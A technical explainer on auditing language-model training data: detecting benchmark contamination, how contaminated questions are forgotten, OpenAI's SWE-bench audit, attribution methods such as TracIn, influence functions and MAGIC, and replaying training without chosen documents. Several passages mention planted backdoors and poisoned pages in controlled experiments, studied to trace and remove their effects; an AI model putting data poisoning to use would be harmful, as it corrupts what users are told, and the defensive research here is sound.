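For an item with a question and an answer, the final score is 0.75 times the question's overlap plus 0.25 times the answer's. If the item also has a passage, the weights are 0.7 for the question, 0.2 for the answer and 0.1 for the passage. A question with fewer than 20 different n-grams gets less weight, and the other parts get more.

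The check is meant to require a closer match for short texts, but the printed formula penalises long matches instead. It leaves the overlap unchanged for matches of up to 20 tokens, then gradually reduces it for longer ones, reaching 0.8 times the original value at 50 tokens. The formula would make sense if it applied to the threshold rather than the overlap, so anyone repeating the check should work from the program's code.

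Ettinger and colleagues set their threshold after examining many matches by hand. *K2-Horizon* used the same program, removed every document that scored 0.85 or more, and required runs of eight tokens for questions instead of the default five. With the standard weights, a page that quotes a question but not its answer scores at most 0.75, so *K2-Horizon* would have kept such pages unless it changed the weights.

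In Olmo 3's data, much of the contamination came from existing collections such as Flan, which is made by inserting benchmark items into templates. Some collections contained complete test or validation sets. To measure the effect, Ettinger and colleagues trained on two versions of a 100-billion-token mix, one with the matching documents and one without. Removing them substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. The team had also removed legitimate practice questions, including more than 60,000 from DROP, so the lower scores don't prove that the model had memorised the answers.

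The program also found that all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into the data. Yet the model did better on GSM8K after the team removed the leaked copies. Marin's developers had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked problems being formatted differently from the test. Finding a question in the training data therefore doesn't prove that the score is too high.

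K2-Horizon's team found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. About 85% of the matches were with the general-knowledge test MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents.

### Reworded and translated questions

The *K2-Horizon* report states that its search can't find reworded or translated questions. This is a serious gap because about three quarters of the training tokens from one large family of web datasets are synthetic, consisting of rewritten pages, translations and question-answer pairs generated from web documents. If an original page quoted a benchmark question, the rewritten page could keep the question's meaning without sharing any eight-token run with it.

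Finding such versions requires the text, not just its hashes. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, describes a search for exact copies and shared eight-word runs, then a search by meaning. In the second search, a neural network converts each training example and benchmark question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. This search has false positives, because two different questions on the same topic, such as worker bees, may also have similar embeddings.

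It is also hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a new question. Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 problems in the training set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Training on solutions to these problems, mixed equally with web text, raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. This was legitimate, but if someone did the same with the test problems, an n-gram search might find nothing.

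### How often the model read a question

Once a search finds a document containing a test question, the ordering log shows each time that document appeared in training. The manifest alone can understate this count because developers repeat some documents on purpose. Olmo 3's data mix, for example, includes up to seven copies of the web pages with the highest quality scores. A question quoted on one of those pages could appear in training seven times even though the manifest lists the page once.

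Counting log entries can also overstate how many times a model trained on a question. K2-Horizon's largest model had problems near step 200,520, and its trainers restarted it from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before going back to step 200,000. A question in the batch for step 200,510 could therefore appear in the log dozens of times, but only its appearance in the attempt that led to the final model counts.

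When a model saw a benchmark question during training matters because later training can erase what the model learned from it. To test this, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, deliberately contaminated their own models' training data. They took questions from seven benchmarks and removed near-duplicates, so that seeing one question wouldn't help with another. They held out 10,000 questions and inserted other groups of questions into the training data 4, 12, 32 or 144 times at random positions. (The description of the method lists 36 instead of 32.) They measured the effect of contamination as the difference in accuracy between a repeated group and the held-out group.

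The first experiments used about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb known as the Chinchilla scaling law. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Weights in the model | Unseen | 4 times | 12 times | 32 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
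| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Training on the benchmark questions even four times raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 points. But most current models train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, and the effect shrinks as the amount of training text grows. For the smallest model, questions repeated 12 times gave an advantage of 18 points at 40 tokens per weight and no clear advantage at 300.

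To see how fast the effect fades, Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model again and inserted all the repeated questions early, between 20 and 40 tokens per weight. Every group still had an advantage after another 20 tokens per weight of clean text, but after 100, even the questions repeated 144 times had none. They then showed benchmark questions four times to a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion weights, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

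An investigator needs a record of each time the model was trained on a benchmark question, not just the last time. Models tended to remember questions best when the repetitions were spread over the whole run, even compared with questions whose repetitions were concentrated near the end.

Suppose the log of a Pythia run shows that the model last trained on the forum post at step 95,000, with another 48,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens, still to come. For a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, that is about 100 tokens per weight, a ratio that was enough to erase the effect in the experiment with the smallest model. For the model with 12 billion weights, the ratio is only about 8, so some of the effect could easily remain. This is a rough guide, since nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for every model size and learning rate.

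### Ten experiments in one training run

Experiments like these are expensive because each usually needs its own training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) combined ten in a single run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and altered 1.8% of the text. One experiment inserted benchmark questions, while others planted backdoors, made-up facts or memorable strings. Because the original model's data order was published, they could use the same data in the same order, apart from the alterations, and compare the two models.

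Benchmark questions inserted four times gave the model an advantage of about one percentage point, and those inserted 144 times gave it 19 points. The small effect of four insertions fits the earlier finding that training on the same text a few times has little effect in a long run. The 19-point advantage shows that forgetting does not cancel the effect of repetitions that continue throughout training.

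The main objection to combining experiments is that one could affect another's result. To test for this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a saved OLMo 2 checkpoint and trained it briefly with about 1% of the data replaced by the material for one experiment. They then measured the outcomes of all ten experiments, and repeated the procedure with each experiment's material. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another, although the method wasn't suitable for the experiment on verbatim memorisation.

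The same test did find that training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. A developer could therefore find no ARC-Challenge questions in the data and still report an inflated score because the data contained ARC-Easy.

### SWE-bench Verified and inference without logs

Outsiders usually have neither the training text nor the log, so they have to infer exposure from the model's answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of this kind. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks based on bugs reported and fixed in public Python projects. A model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Since the original fixes are public, a model may have trained on them.

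OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which wasn't clearly specified in the task. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. It gave GPT-5 the task's description, original fix and tests, and let it change its approach over 15 turns. A second model judged how much task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples chosen for publication.

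All three models reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the exact change to a pattern for checking usernames. This is strong evidence that the task was in its training data, because the number doesn't describe the task. An example from GPT-5.2 is weaker because the model was told that the program shouldn't query a database when the username was missing, and a good programmer could guess most of the fix from that. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which was in the original fix and not in the prompt.

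The audit is a limited measure of contamination. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model recalled. Failure to recall a fix doesn't prove that the model never read it, since the questioning may have missed it or the model may have forgotten. Exact recall doesn't always mean that the exact text was in the data. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the model completed 74.4% of a set of sequences word for word without having trained on those exact sequences. That experiment altered 1.1 billion tokens to test this possibility, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary data.

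OpenAI also competes with the other two developers whose models it tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that calling a benchmark contaminated could cast doubt on rivals' scores. The published examples included OpenAI's own model, which makes the finding more credible, but logs from all three would have allowed a more even comparison.

The audit recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination on that benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were faulty. Data records could not have revealed these faults, because they were in the tasks and their tests.

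Other methods test for a statistical preference instead of recall. Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) give a model a quiz in which one option is the original wording of a test item and the others have some words replaced. On a quiz of 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random would pick the original about 25 times, and the chance of it doing so 40 or more times is less than one in a thousand. But a model might also pick the original because it sounds more natural, so the quiz needs a control, such as items written after the model's training ended.

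Signals are even weaker for text that a model was trained on only once. Bordt and Pawelczyk tried to identify such text in their model's training data by looking for unusually low loss, but did no better than chance. A lookup in the data would have found it immediately.

| | Direct lookup | Questioning the model |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Complete records and a matching rule | Access to the model |
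| Misses | Rewordings, undeclared data | Text the model forgot or didn't reveal |
| False positives | Common phrases | Good guesses, text with natural wording |
| Shows | Presence, number of readings, timing | What the model can still recall |

Direct lookup is much more reliable for deciding whether a question was in the data, but neither method measures how much contamination raised the score. To measure that, an investigator has to compare the model's performance on contaminated questions with its performance on equally difficult new ones, or train a second model without the contaminated text.

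### Comparing lists without showing them

A lookup normally requires the benchmark's owner to share the questions or the developer to share the training text. For example, an owner using Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public checking service, uploads the questions or links to a public copy. The owner of a secret exam wouldn't want to do that, and a developer may not want to share its training text either.

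If the two parties exchanged ordinary hashes, the developer could compare the exam's hashes with hashes of its own text and read every question that matched. A cryptographic method called private set intersection avoids this. It lets the parties find the items their lists share without revealing the others.

In a small example, a hash function turns each run of words into a number below 23. The exam's owner has 4 and 9, and the developer has 2, 9 and 13. Each also picks a secret number, 3 for the owner and 5 for the developer. All the results below are remainders after division by 23.

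| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The owner raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends them | 4³, 9³ | 18, 16 |
| The developer raises them to the power 5 and returns them in the same order | 18⁵, 16⁵ | 3, 6 |
| The developer raises its own numbers to the power 5 and sends them shuffled | 13⁵, 2⁵, 9⁵ | 4, 9, 8 |
| The owner raises those to the power 3 | 4³, 9³, 8³ | 18, 16, 6 |

6 appears in both of the owner's final lists, because raising 9 to the power 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to the power 5 and then 3. It is second in the returned list, so the owner learns that the developer also has 9. The developer has seen only 18 and 16, and can't work back to the exam without the owner's secret number. With numbers this small, the developer could try every power, but real systems use numbers so large that this is infeasible.

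For a full pretraining dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the developer would have to send about 480 TB, because the dataset contains nearly 15 trillion runs of words and each takes 32 bytes. The two sides could cut this to about 4.8 TB by agreeing to compare only runs whose ordinary hash is divisible by 100. A question with 50 runs would then have a 39% chance of keeping at least one, so if an exam of 500 such questions had fully leaked, about 200 of them would still match.

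Both sides also have to enter their true lists. A developer could leave out the contaminated documents, and an owner could add text from outside the exam to find out what else the developer has. Linking the developer's entries to a manifest published earlier would help, but the developer would have to prove the link without revealing the text. The basic method compares exact values, so it misses paraphrases, as an ordinary n-gram search does.

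Ettinger and colleagues and K2-Horizon's team did not need this method because they had both the training data and the benchmark questions. It would be more useful for privately written tests, which OpenAI plans to keep funding because public ones leak.

### What a clean result covers

If a search finds no test questions, the result applies only to the text searched. Ettinger and colleagues used decon to search the data from Olmo 3's middle stage of training and the stage that followed, which taught the model to handle long texts. They focused on these stages because models best remember the text they see late in training, so their result doesn't cover the first and largest stage. K2-Horizon's team searched for questions from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report. Anyone who later tests the model on one of the other benchmarks can't assume that its questions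 are absent from the training data.

A developer could also have trained the model on undeclared data or started from another model's weights. Liu and Sharma's exclusion queries, which check that a passage wasn't used in training, likewise depend on a complete training record.

Synthetic data can introduce contamination that a training run's own log doesn't show. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, among other models, to write or rewrite training text for Olmo 3. Those models may have been trained on benchmark questions without their developers disclosing it, and could have reproduced the content in new words. The Olmo 3 records can identify the synthetic documents, but any evidence of what the other models were trained on would be in their developers' logs.

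## Attributing a model's behaviour to training examples

An ordering log can show that a model was trained on the web page praising the pesticide at step 61,340. To decide whether the page helped cause the false answer, an investigator needs to know how the answer would have differed without it. Training-data attribution methods are meant to estimate this difference, preferably without retraining the model for every document.

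The table shows what happens to the one-weight model from earlier if the program skips document A. The targets are 8 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C.

| Order | Final weight | Final weight without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

The same document has three and a half times as much effect when it comes last in training as when it comes first. How much it affected a particular model therefore depends on the order of that model's training data.

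Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish two questions about removing a document from the training data. A developer choosing data for its next model wants to know how the removal would change a newly trained model on average, over many random orders and starting weights. An investigator wants to know how one existing model would have turned out without the document, given the same order and starting weights. Ilyas and Engstrom call this second task single-model attribution. It requires an ordering log, and a method could in principle get it exactly right because only the data changes.

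### TracIn

One of the simplest methods is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, developed at Google. It adds up how much the loss on a test text fell each time the model trained on a given document. Suppose step t changes the weights from θₜ₋₁ to θₜ. If the change is small, the loss on a test text z′ changes by about

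L(θₜ, z′) − L(θₜ₋₁, z′) ≈ ∇L(θₜ₋₁, z′) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

The dot means that we multiply matching entries of the two lists and add the results. If the batch contains only document z, the basic update formula gives θₜ − θₜ₋₁ = −ηₜ∇L(θₜ₋₁, z). The loss on z′ therefore falls by about ηₜ times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding this up over every step that used z gives the score:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(θₜ₋₁, z) · ∇L(θₜ₋₁, z′)

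If a batch holds b documents and the program averages their gradients, each document gets 1/b of this amount. A positive score means that training on z made the test text more likely. When z′ is the false answer about the pesticide, the documents with the highest scores are the suspected causes.

Suppose a model has two weights, each batch holds one document, and the log shows that the model read the suspect page at steps 1,000 and 5,000.

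| Step | Learning rate | Gradient for the page | Gradient for the false answer | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | (1, −2) | (1, 1) | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.05 |

The total is 0.45. The first reading made the false answer more likely, and the second made it slightly less likely.

The ordering log shows which steps to include in the sum. It also shows which updates the program skipped and which sequences a filter excluded from the loss. These should add nothing to the sum. The learning rates come from the training settings. Computing the gradients requires the page's text and the weights just before each step, and an investigator can get those weights only by replaying the run from a checkpoint.

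### Using a few checkpoints instead of every step

To avoid the replay, Garima and colleagues propose a shortcut called TracInCP, which calculates the gradients only at saved checkpoints and adds up the results. They assume that the model reads every document exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, so the calculation doesn't depend on the order of the documents. Suppose the model in the example has checkpoints at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000.

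| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Gradient for the page | Gradient for the false answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The shortcut gives 0.6 instead of 0.45, partly because it counts the checkpoint at step 4,000 even though the model wasn't trained on the page between steps 2,000 and 4,000. An investigator with the log can leave that checkpoint out and get 0.4, which is closer but still doesn't show that training on the page a second time made the false answer less likely.

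The assumption suits small image classifiers, which go through their data many times, but it suits language models poorly. If a Pythia model read a page once, the shortcut would add up contributions from all 143 regular checkpoints for that single reading. Garima and colleagues suggest that ignoring the order is in a sense an improvement, because another run would use a different order. That is a fair point about the average model, but it doesn't help someone investigating a specific one.

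In a test on a small classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978, so the small-change approximation worked well. Using checkpoints instead of every step added more error. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, and using more checkpoints improved the match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

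Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures, and used TracIn to rank the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for two older methods. This makes TracIn useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't show that removing a highly ranked image would change the model by the predicted amount.

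TracIn's ideal form also assumes plain gradient descent with one example per batch, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. In addition, TracIn does not account for what happens after each step. In the order A, B, C, document A moves the weight by 4, and TracIn would score A on that full move even though B and C later undo most of it, leaving only 1.

### Influence functions

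Influence functions are an older method that uses only the finished model. The formula is

Inf(z, z′) = −∇L(θ̂, z′) · H⁻¹ ∇L(θ̂, z)

where θ̂ stands for the final weights and H is the Hessian, a table that describes how each entry of the gradient changes when each weight changes. For a model with 1 billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, so practical versions have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training continued until the weights settled at a minimum of the loss. Developers of large language models normally stop well before that.

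An investigator can use influence functions without an ordering log, but the scores then can't reflect the order. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that two identical documents always get the same score, wherever they occurred in training. Suppose the one-weight model reads A, B, C and then A again, which gives a final weight of 5.5. Without the first A the weight would be 5, a difference of 0.5, and without the last it would be 3, a difference of 2.5. An influence function would still give both readings of A the same score.

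Copies also complicate the counterfactual question. As with the poisoned documents, removing one of ten copies of a page may change almost nothing, even though the ten together caused the false answer. Garima and colleagues raise this objection to methods based on removing single examples. TracIn avoids the problem by measuring how much each reading of an example changed the loss. The other remedy is to ask what would change if all ten copies were removed at once.

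### Following the training path

To estimate the lasting effect of a document, a method has to track how each later step changed it. Researchers call this unrolling the training run. Wang and colleagues use a formula from earlier work for the change in the final loss on z′ if the program had left z out of step s:

change ≈ ηₛ ∇L(θ̂, z′) · [∏ (I − ηₖHₖ)] ∇L(θₛ₋₁, z)

The product in square brackets covers every step k after s. Hₖ is the Hessian for the batch at step k, and I is the identity matrix. Each factor describes how one later update shrinks, stretches or turns the original change to the weights. In the one-weight model, every Hessian is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each later step halves the change. The first A in the order A, B, C, A moves the weight by 4, and the three later steps reduce this to 4 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.5, as found above. The formula is exact here only because the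 loss is quadratic.

Nearly every term depends on the data order, because the calculation uses the batch that contained z and the batches from every later step.

For each document, Wang and colleagues calculate everything except the gradient for z′ in advance and store the result, which they call the document's data value embedding. Each new question then takes only one dot product per document. They calculate the embeddings backwards from the last training step, and the results show how documents interact. For example, if many similar documents follow an early one about quantum computing, the early document's influence shrinks because the later ones teach the same material.

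For a model with 1 billion weights, storing a full gradient for each of the 146 million sequences in a Pythia run would take about 590 million gigabytes. Wang and colleagues store the gradients in a more compact form and replace the Hessian with an approximation built from gradients.

Researchers trained a Pythia model with 410 million weights on 1% of the Pile and found that data had a strong influence briefly at the start, a weak influence for a long period, and a growing influence towards the end. In a separate test, they picked better training batches only during the early and late phases, which together made up less than half of training. This improved the model about as much as picking batches throughout.

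Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, that the formula can be badly wrong if it assumes a different optimiser from the one used in training. They left individual examples out of single steps, completed the training, and compared the real effects with the predictions. They tested both the usual formula, which assumes plain gradient descent, and a version for AdamW, the optimiser they had used. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and real effects.

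| Model | Learning rate | Usual formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Deng and colleagues say that a recorded training log makes the batches and learning rates easy to match. The largest remaining mismatch was the optimiser. Once that was corrected, most of the error came from treating each change as small. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, so the method is least reliable for documents used early in a long run.

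### MAGIC

MAGIC avoids many of these approximations by calculating exactly how the final loss would respond to a tiny change in the importance of each document. It uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). The algorithm starts from the finished model and goes backwards through the run. At every step it loads the saved or recalculated weights, the optimiser state and the exact batch. It then calculates how much each document in that batch contributed, so it attributes contributions to the wrong documents if the log lists the wrong batch.

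Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by repeatedly removing a different random 1% of the training data and retraining with everything else fixed. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model with 2 billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. The comparison puts those methods at a disadvantage because they estimate how a model behaves on average across training runs.

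The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. The predictions also get worse as more data is removed, because the program measures the effect of a tiny change and assumes that complete removal has a proportionally larger effect.

Random removals are an easier test than many real investigations. Gunn (2026) notes in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that they may provide little evidence about the effect of removing many closely related examples. Poisoned documents are such a group, and adding up their small separate effects could greatly underestimate the effect of removing them all.

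MAGIC also needs training to be "smooth", meaning that a small change in the data must not make the result jump unpredictably. Ordinary training often isn't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of training beforehand can fix this, but MAGIC then can't attribute any of the model's behaviour to the data from those steps.

Explaining one answer takes three to five times as much computation as the original training. This gives a score for every document, but a second answer requires a new calculation. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by analysing mixtures of answers. Suppose one document has an effect of 2 on the first answer and 0 on the second, while another has effects of 1 and 3. Analysing the sum of the two answers gives 2 for the first document and 4 for the second. These totals don't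 show how much each document affected each answer, so the program combines several mixtures with some extra calculations to estimate the separate effects.

| Backward passes for 500 predictions | Image classifier | Language model, 92 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

These are rank correlations after removing 1% of the data. Using a tenth of the backward passes loses more than half the accuracy, although Chen and colleagues' method did better than the simpler ways of saving computation they tried.

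Gunn instead proposes doing more work during training so that later questions take little computation to answer. The program prepares compressed summaries, each the size of a model, from which an investigator could estimate the effect of removing any small group of documents. An artist could use this method to estimate whether a model would have produced a similar picture without the artist's work. The number of summaries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, so reducing the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as much storage and computation. Gunn proves that the method works if the model's outputs aren't too sensitive to small changes in the data, but has tested this condition only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

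### Studies that use the published order

Lesci and colleagues estimate what a Pythia model memorised without predicting the effect of removing examples. They treat the model's published data order as an experiment. At any checkpoint, they can compare the model's average performance on a batch it was trained on with its performance on text it was never trained on. They prove that the difference equals the average memorisation caused by training, provided that the model would have performed equally well on both sets of text if it had been trained on neither. This assumption is reasonable because the order is random.

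For example, suppose the average loss at step 62,000 is 2.70 on the batch from step 61,000 and 2.75 on text the model has not trained on. The estimated effect of training on the batch is the difference, 0.05. If the batch's loss was already 0.02 lower than the other text's just before step 61,000, subtracting that earlier difference reduces the estimate to 0.03. This method requires no retraining, but it averages over 1,024 sequences, so it can't isolate the effect of one page.

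In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) study which training batches a finished model retains best. They measure the final model's loss on each batch and plot it against the step at which the model first trained on that batch. This re-evaluation curve would be flat if the model retained every batch equally well. The researchers, who work at the chip company Cerebras, made about 600 curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. They used their own training runs, but anyone with a reliable log, the data and the final weights could do the same for another model.

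The lowest point often came before the end of training. One reason is weight decay, the part of AdamW that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If a step shrinks the old weights by a share a, the contributions of all earlier updates shrink by the same share, and the new update enters with a share of a. The size of a is proportional to the learning rate, which developers usually lower near the end. Suppose the last three steps have unrealistically large shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their updates make up the following shares of the final weights:

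| Step | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Second from last | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Last | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second-to-last update contributes most because the learning rate was still high and little training followed. Bergsma and colleagues found that the updates' contributions predict much of the curve's shape. The prediction also needs a correction for early batches, whose updates become less useful as the rest of the model changes.

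They tested whether the curve matters in practice by training ten models with 610 million weights, each with 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. Under all three learning-rate schedules, the model performed best on code when this text came at the lowest part of the curve. In one schedule, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the best place for the text was before this drop. An investigator could use such a curve with the log to judge whether a model is likely to have retained a benchmark question or a poisoned page.

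Bergsma and colleagues measured how well the model still predicts a batch it was trained on, while Wang and colleagues measured how much a batch changed the final loss on other text. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict, since Wang and colleagues found that data from the very beginning of training has a strong influence. An early batch could change the model in a way that affects everything it learns later, even if the model forgets the text.

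### OLMoTrace

Ai2's OLMoTrace searches the training text of an OLMo model for long passages that match the model's answer word for word, and shows the user the documents that contain them. The search needs an index of the training text but no gradients, checkpoints or ordering log.

OLMoTrace can quickly show where a quotation or an unusual phrase might have come from, but it can't establish that a document caused the answer. If a model's answer includes the claim that the pesticide "poses no danger to adult honey bees", OLMoTrace might find a page that quotes this phrase in order to refute it. It would miss a page that makes the same false claim in different words. The log could rule out a matching document that never entered training, or show how often the model was trained on it, but the match still wouldn't be evidence that the document caused the answer.

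### Replay with documents removed

The most direct way to answer the counterfactual question is to run the training again without the documents. X, whose log uses a 32-byte record for each microbatch, shows that "without" needs a precise definition. It replaces each removed document with a zero-weight dummy sequence and leaves the rest of the batch unchanged, so the random seeds, learning rates and batch boundaries stay the same. Packing the remaining documents into new batches would change nearly every later batch.

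X's program also sums the losses in a batch instead of averaging them. Suppose three documents have gradients of 2, 6 and 4. Their average is 4, and the average of the first two is also 4, so removing the third would appear to make no difference. With a sum, the total falls from 12 to 8, and the other two documents contribute the same amount as before. If every document in a batch has been removed, the program skips the update.

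To test the system, X reran the training with the documents masked, then reran it on a copy of the data with them removed. The two results had to match in every bit, including the optimiser's running averages.

| Model | Removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | Four different selections, from 0.1% to 5% | Exact match |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 1,013 of 20,256 examples | Exact match |
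| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 400 of 4,000 examples | Exact match |

With the smallest model, X also tried repacking the data and deleting the examples from their batches. Each method produced different weights from masking. Neither method is wrong, but an investigator has to state which counterfactual the result refers to.

These were short runs of additional training on finished models, not repeats of their pretraining. Each test ran on one graphics processor with fixed software. The masked run and the repeat also shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both. The arithmetic library used for OPEN-1B might help extend the approach to clusters of processors, but Donaghy and colleagues used it to verify steps, not to remove documents.

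An exact replay doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour. The Llama examples were questions and answers about fictional authors, and removing them hardly changed the model's scores on those questions. X didn't test the model on these authors before this training, so the model may have learned very little from the examples.

The amount of training that must be repeated depends on when the model first read one of the removed documents. Replay can start from the last checkpoint before that step, so removing a document that first appears near the end of a run requires fairly little retraining. The page that the beekeeping association found entered training for the first time at step 20,117 of 143,000, so removing all three readings means starting at step 20,000 and repeating 86% of the run.

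A large group of scattered documents is worse. If m documents fall at random among T positions, the first is expected at position

(T + 1) / (m + 1)

If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random across 143,000 steps, the first is expected at about step 570 (143,001 / 251). Even with a checkpoint from just before that step, the investigator would have to repeat about 99.6% of the run. In X's test on a model with 2.8 billion weights, removing a random 5% of the examples also meant starting from the beginning, and the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

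One replay shows how removing a particular group of documents changes every answer, and testing another group requires another replay. MAGIC instead estimates how every document affected a particular answer, so the calculation must be repeated for each answer under investigation. An investigator with enough computing power could use MAGIC to identify the documents that probably influenced an answer most, then use replay to confirm the effect of removing them together.

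### Attribution for the largest models

By 2026, the most accurate of these tests had reached models with 2 to 3 billion weights, and they covered fine-tuning or short additional training. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had applied EK-FAC, a form of influence function, to a model with 52 billion weights. But EK-FAC did no better than guessing in the Gemma test, and checking its scores on a much larger model would require training that model again, which takes a lot of compute.

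The better methods need more computation for longer runs. For the 15-trillion-token run considered earlier, a MAGIC calculation for a single answer would take 6 to 10 million processor-hours, assuming the method worked at that scale at all.

Some of the best evidence about pretraining data still comes from planned experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk, for example, directly measured the effect of their changes to OLMo 2's training data, but they had chosen those changes in advance. None of these studies shows that a method can trace an unexpected answer from a frontier model to the pretraining documents that caused it.

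## Limiting what the records reveal about the data mixture

The records that help an investigator would also save a competitor a lot of research. Few organisations can afford the experiments needed to choose data sources and their proportions, according to *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The developers of the strongest models treat the results as trade secrets.

### What a full log gives away

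A competitor who had the full ordering log and the manifest's metadata could work out most of the recipe by counting.

| What the competitor learns | How |
|---|---|
| Sources and their shares | Add up the tokens read from each source |
| Changes during the run | Repeat the count for each block of 1,000 steps |
| Repetition | Count how often each document appears |
| Filtering | Check which pages of a public crawl are missing |
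| Use of synthetic data | Find the documents whose listed source is another model |

In the Mellum 2 run, for example, the count would show both increases in the share of code, and in Olmo 3 it would show which web pages the team repeated. Both developers published these facts, but a closed developer might have needed months of experiments to make similar choices. The timing is also valuable, since Bergsma and colleagues found that the same code-heavy text helped a model more at some points in training than at others.

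Removing the names of the sources hides less than one might expect. Suppose a log contains nothing but document numbers:

| Part of the run | Documents read |
|---|---|
| First half | 3, 0, 6, 1, 5, 2, 7, 4 |
| Second half | 8, 6, 9, 7, 8, 6, 9, 7 |

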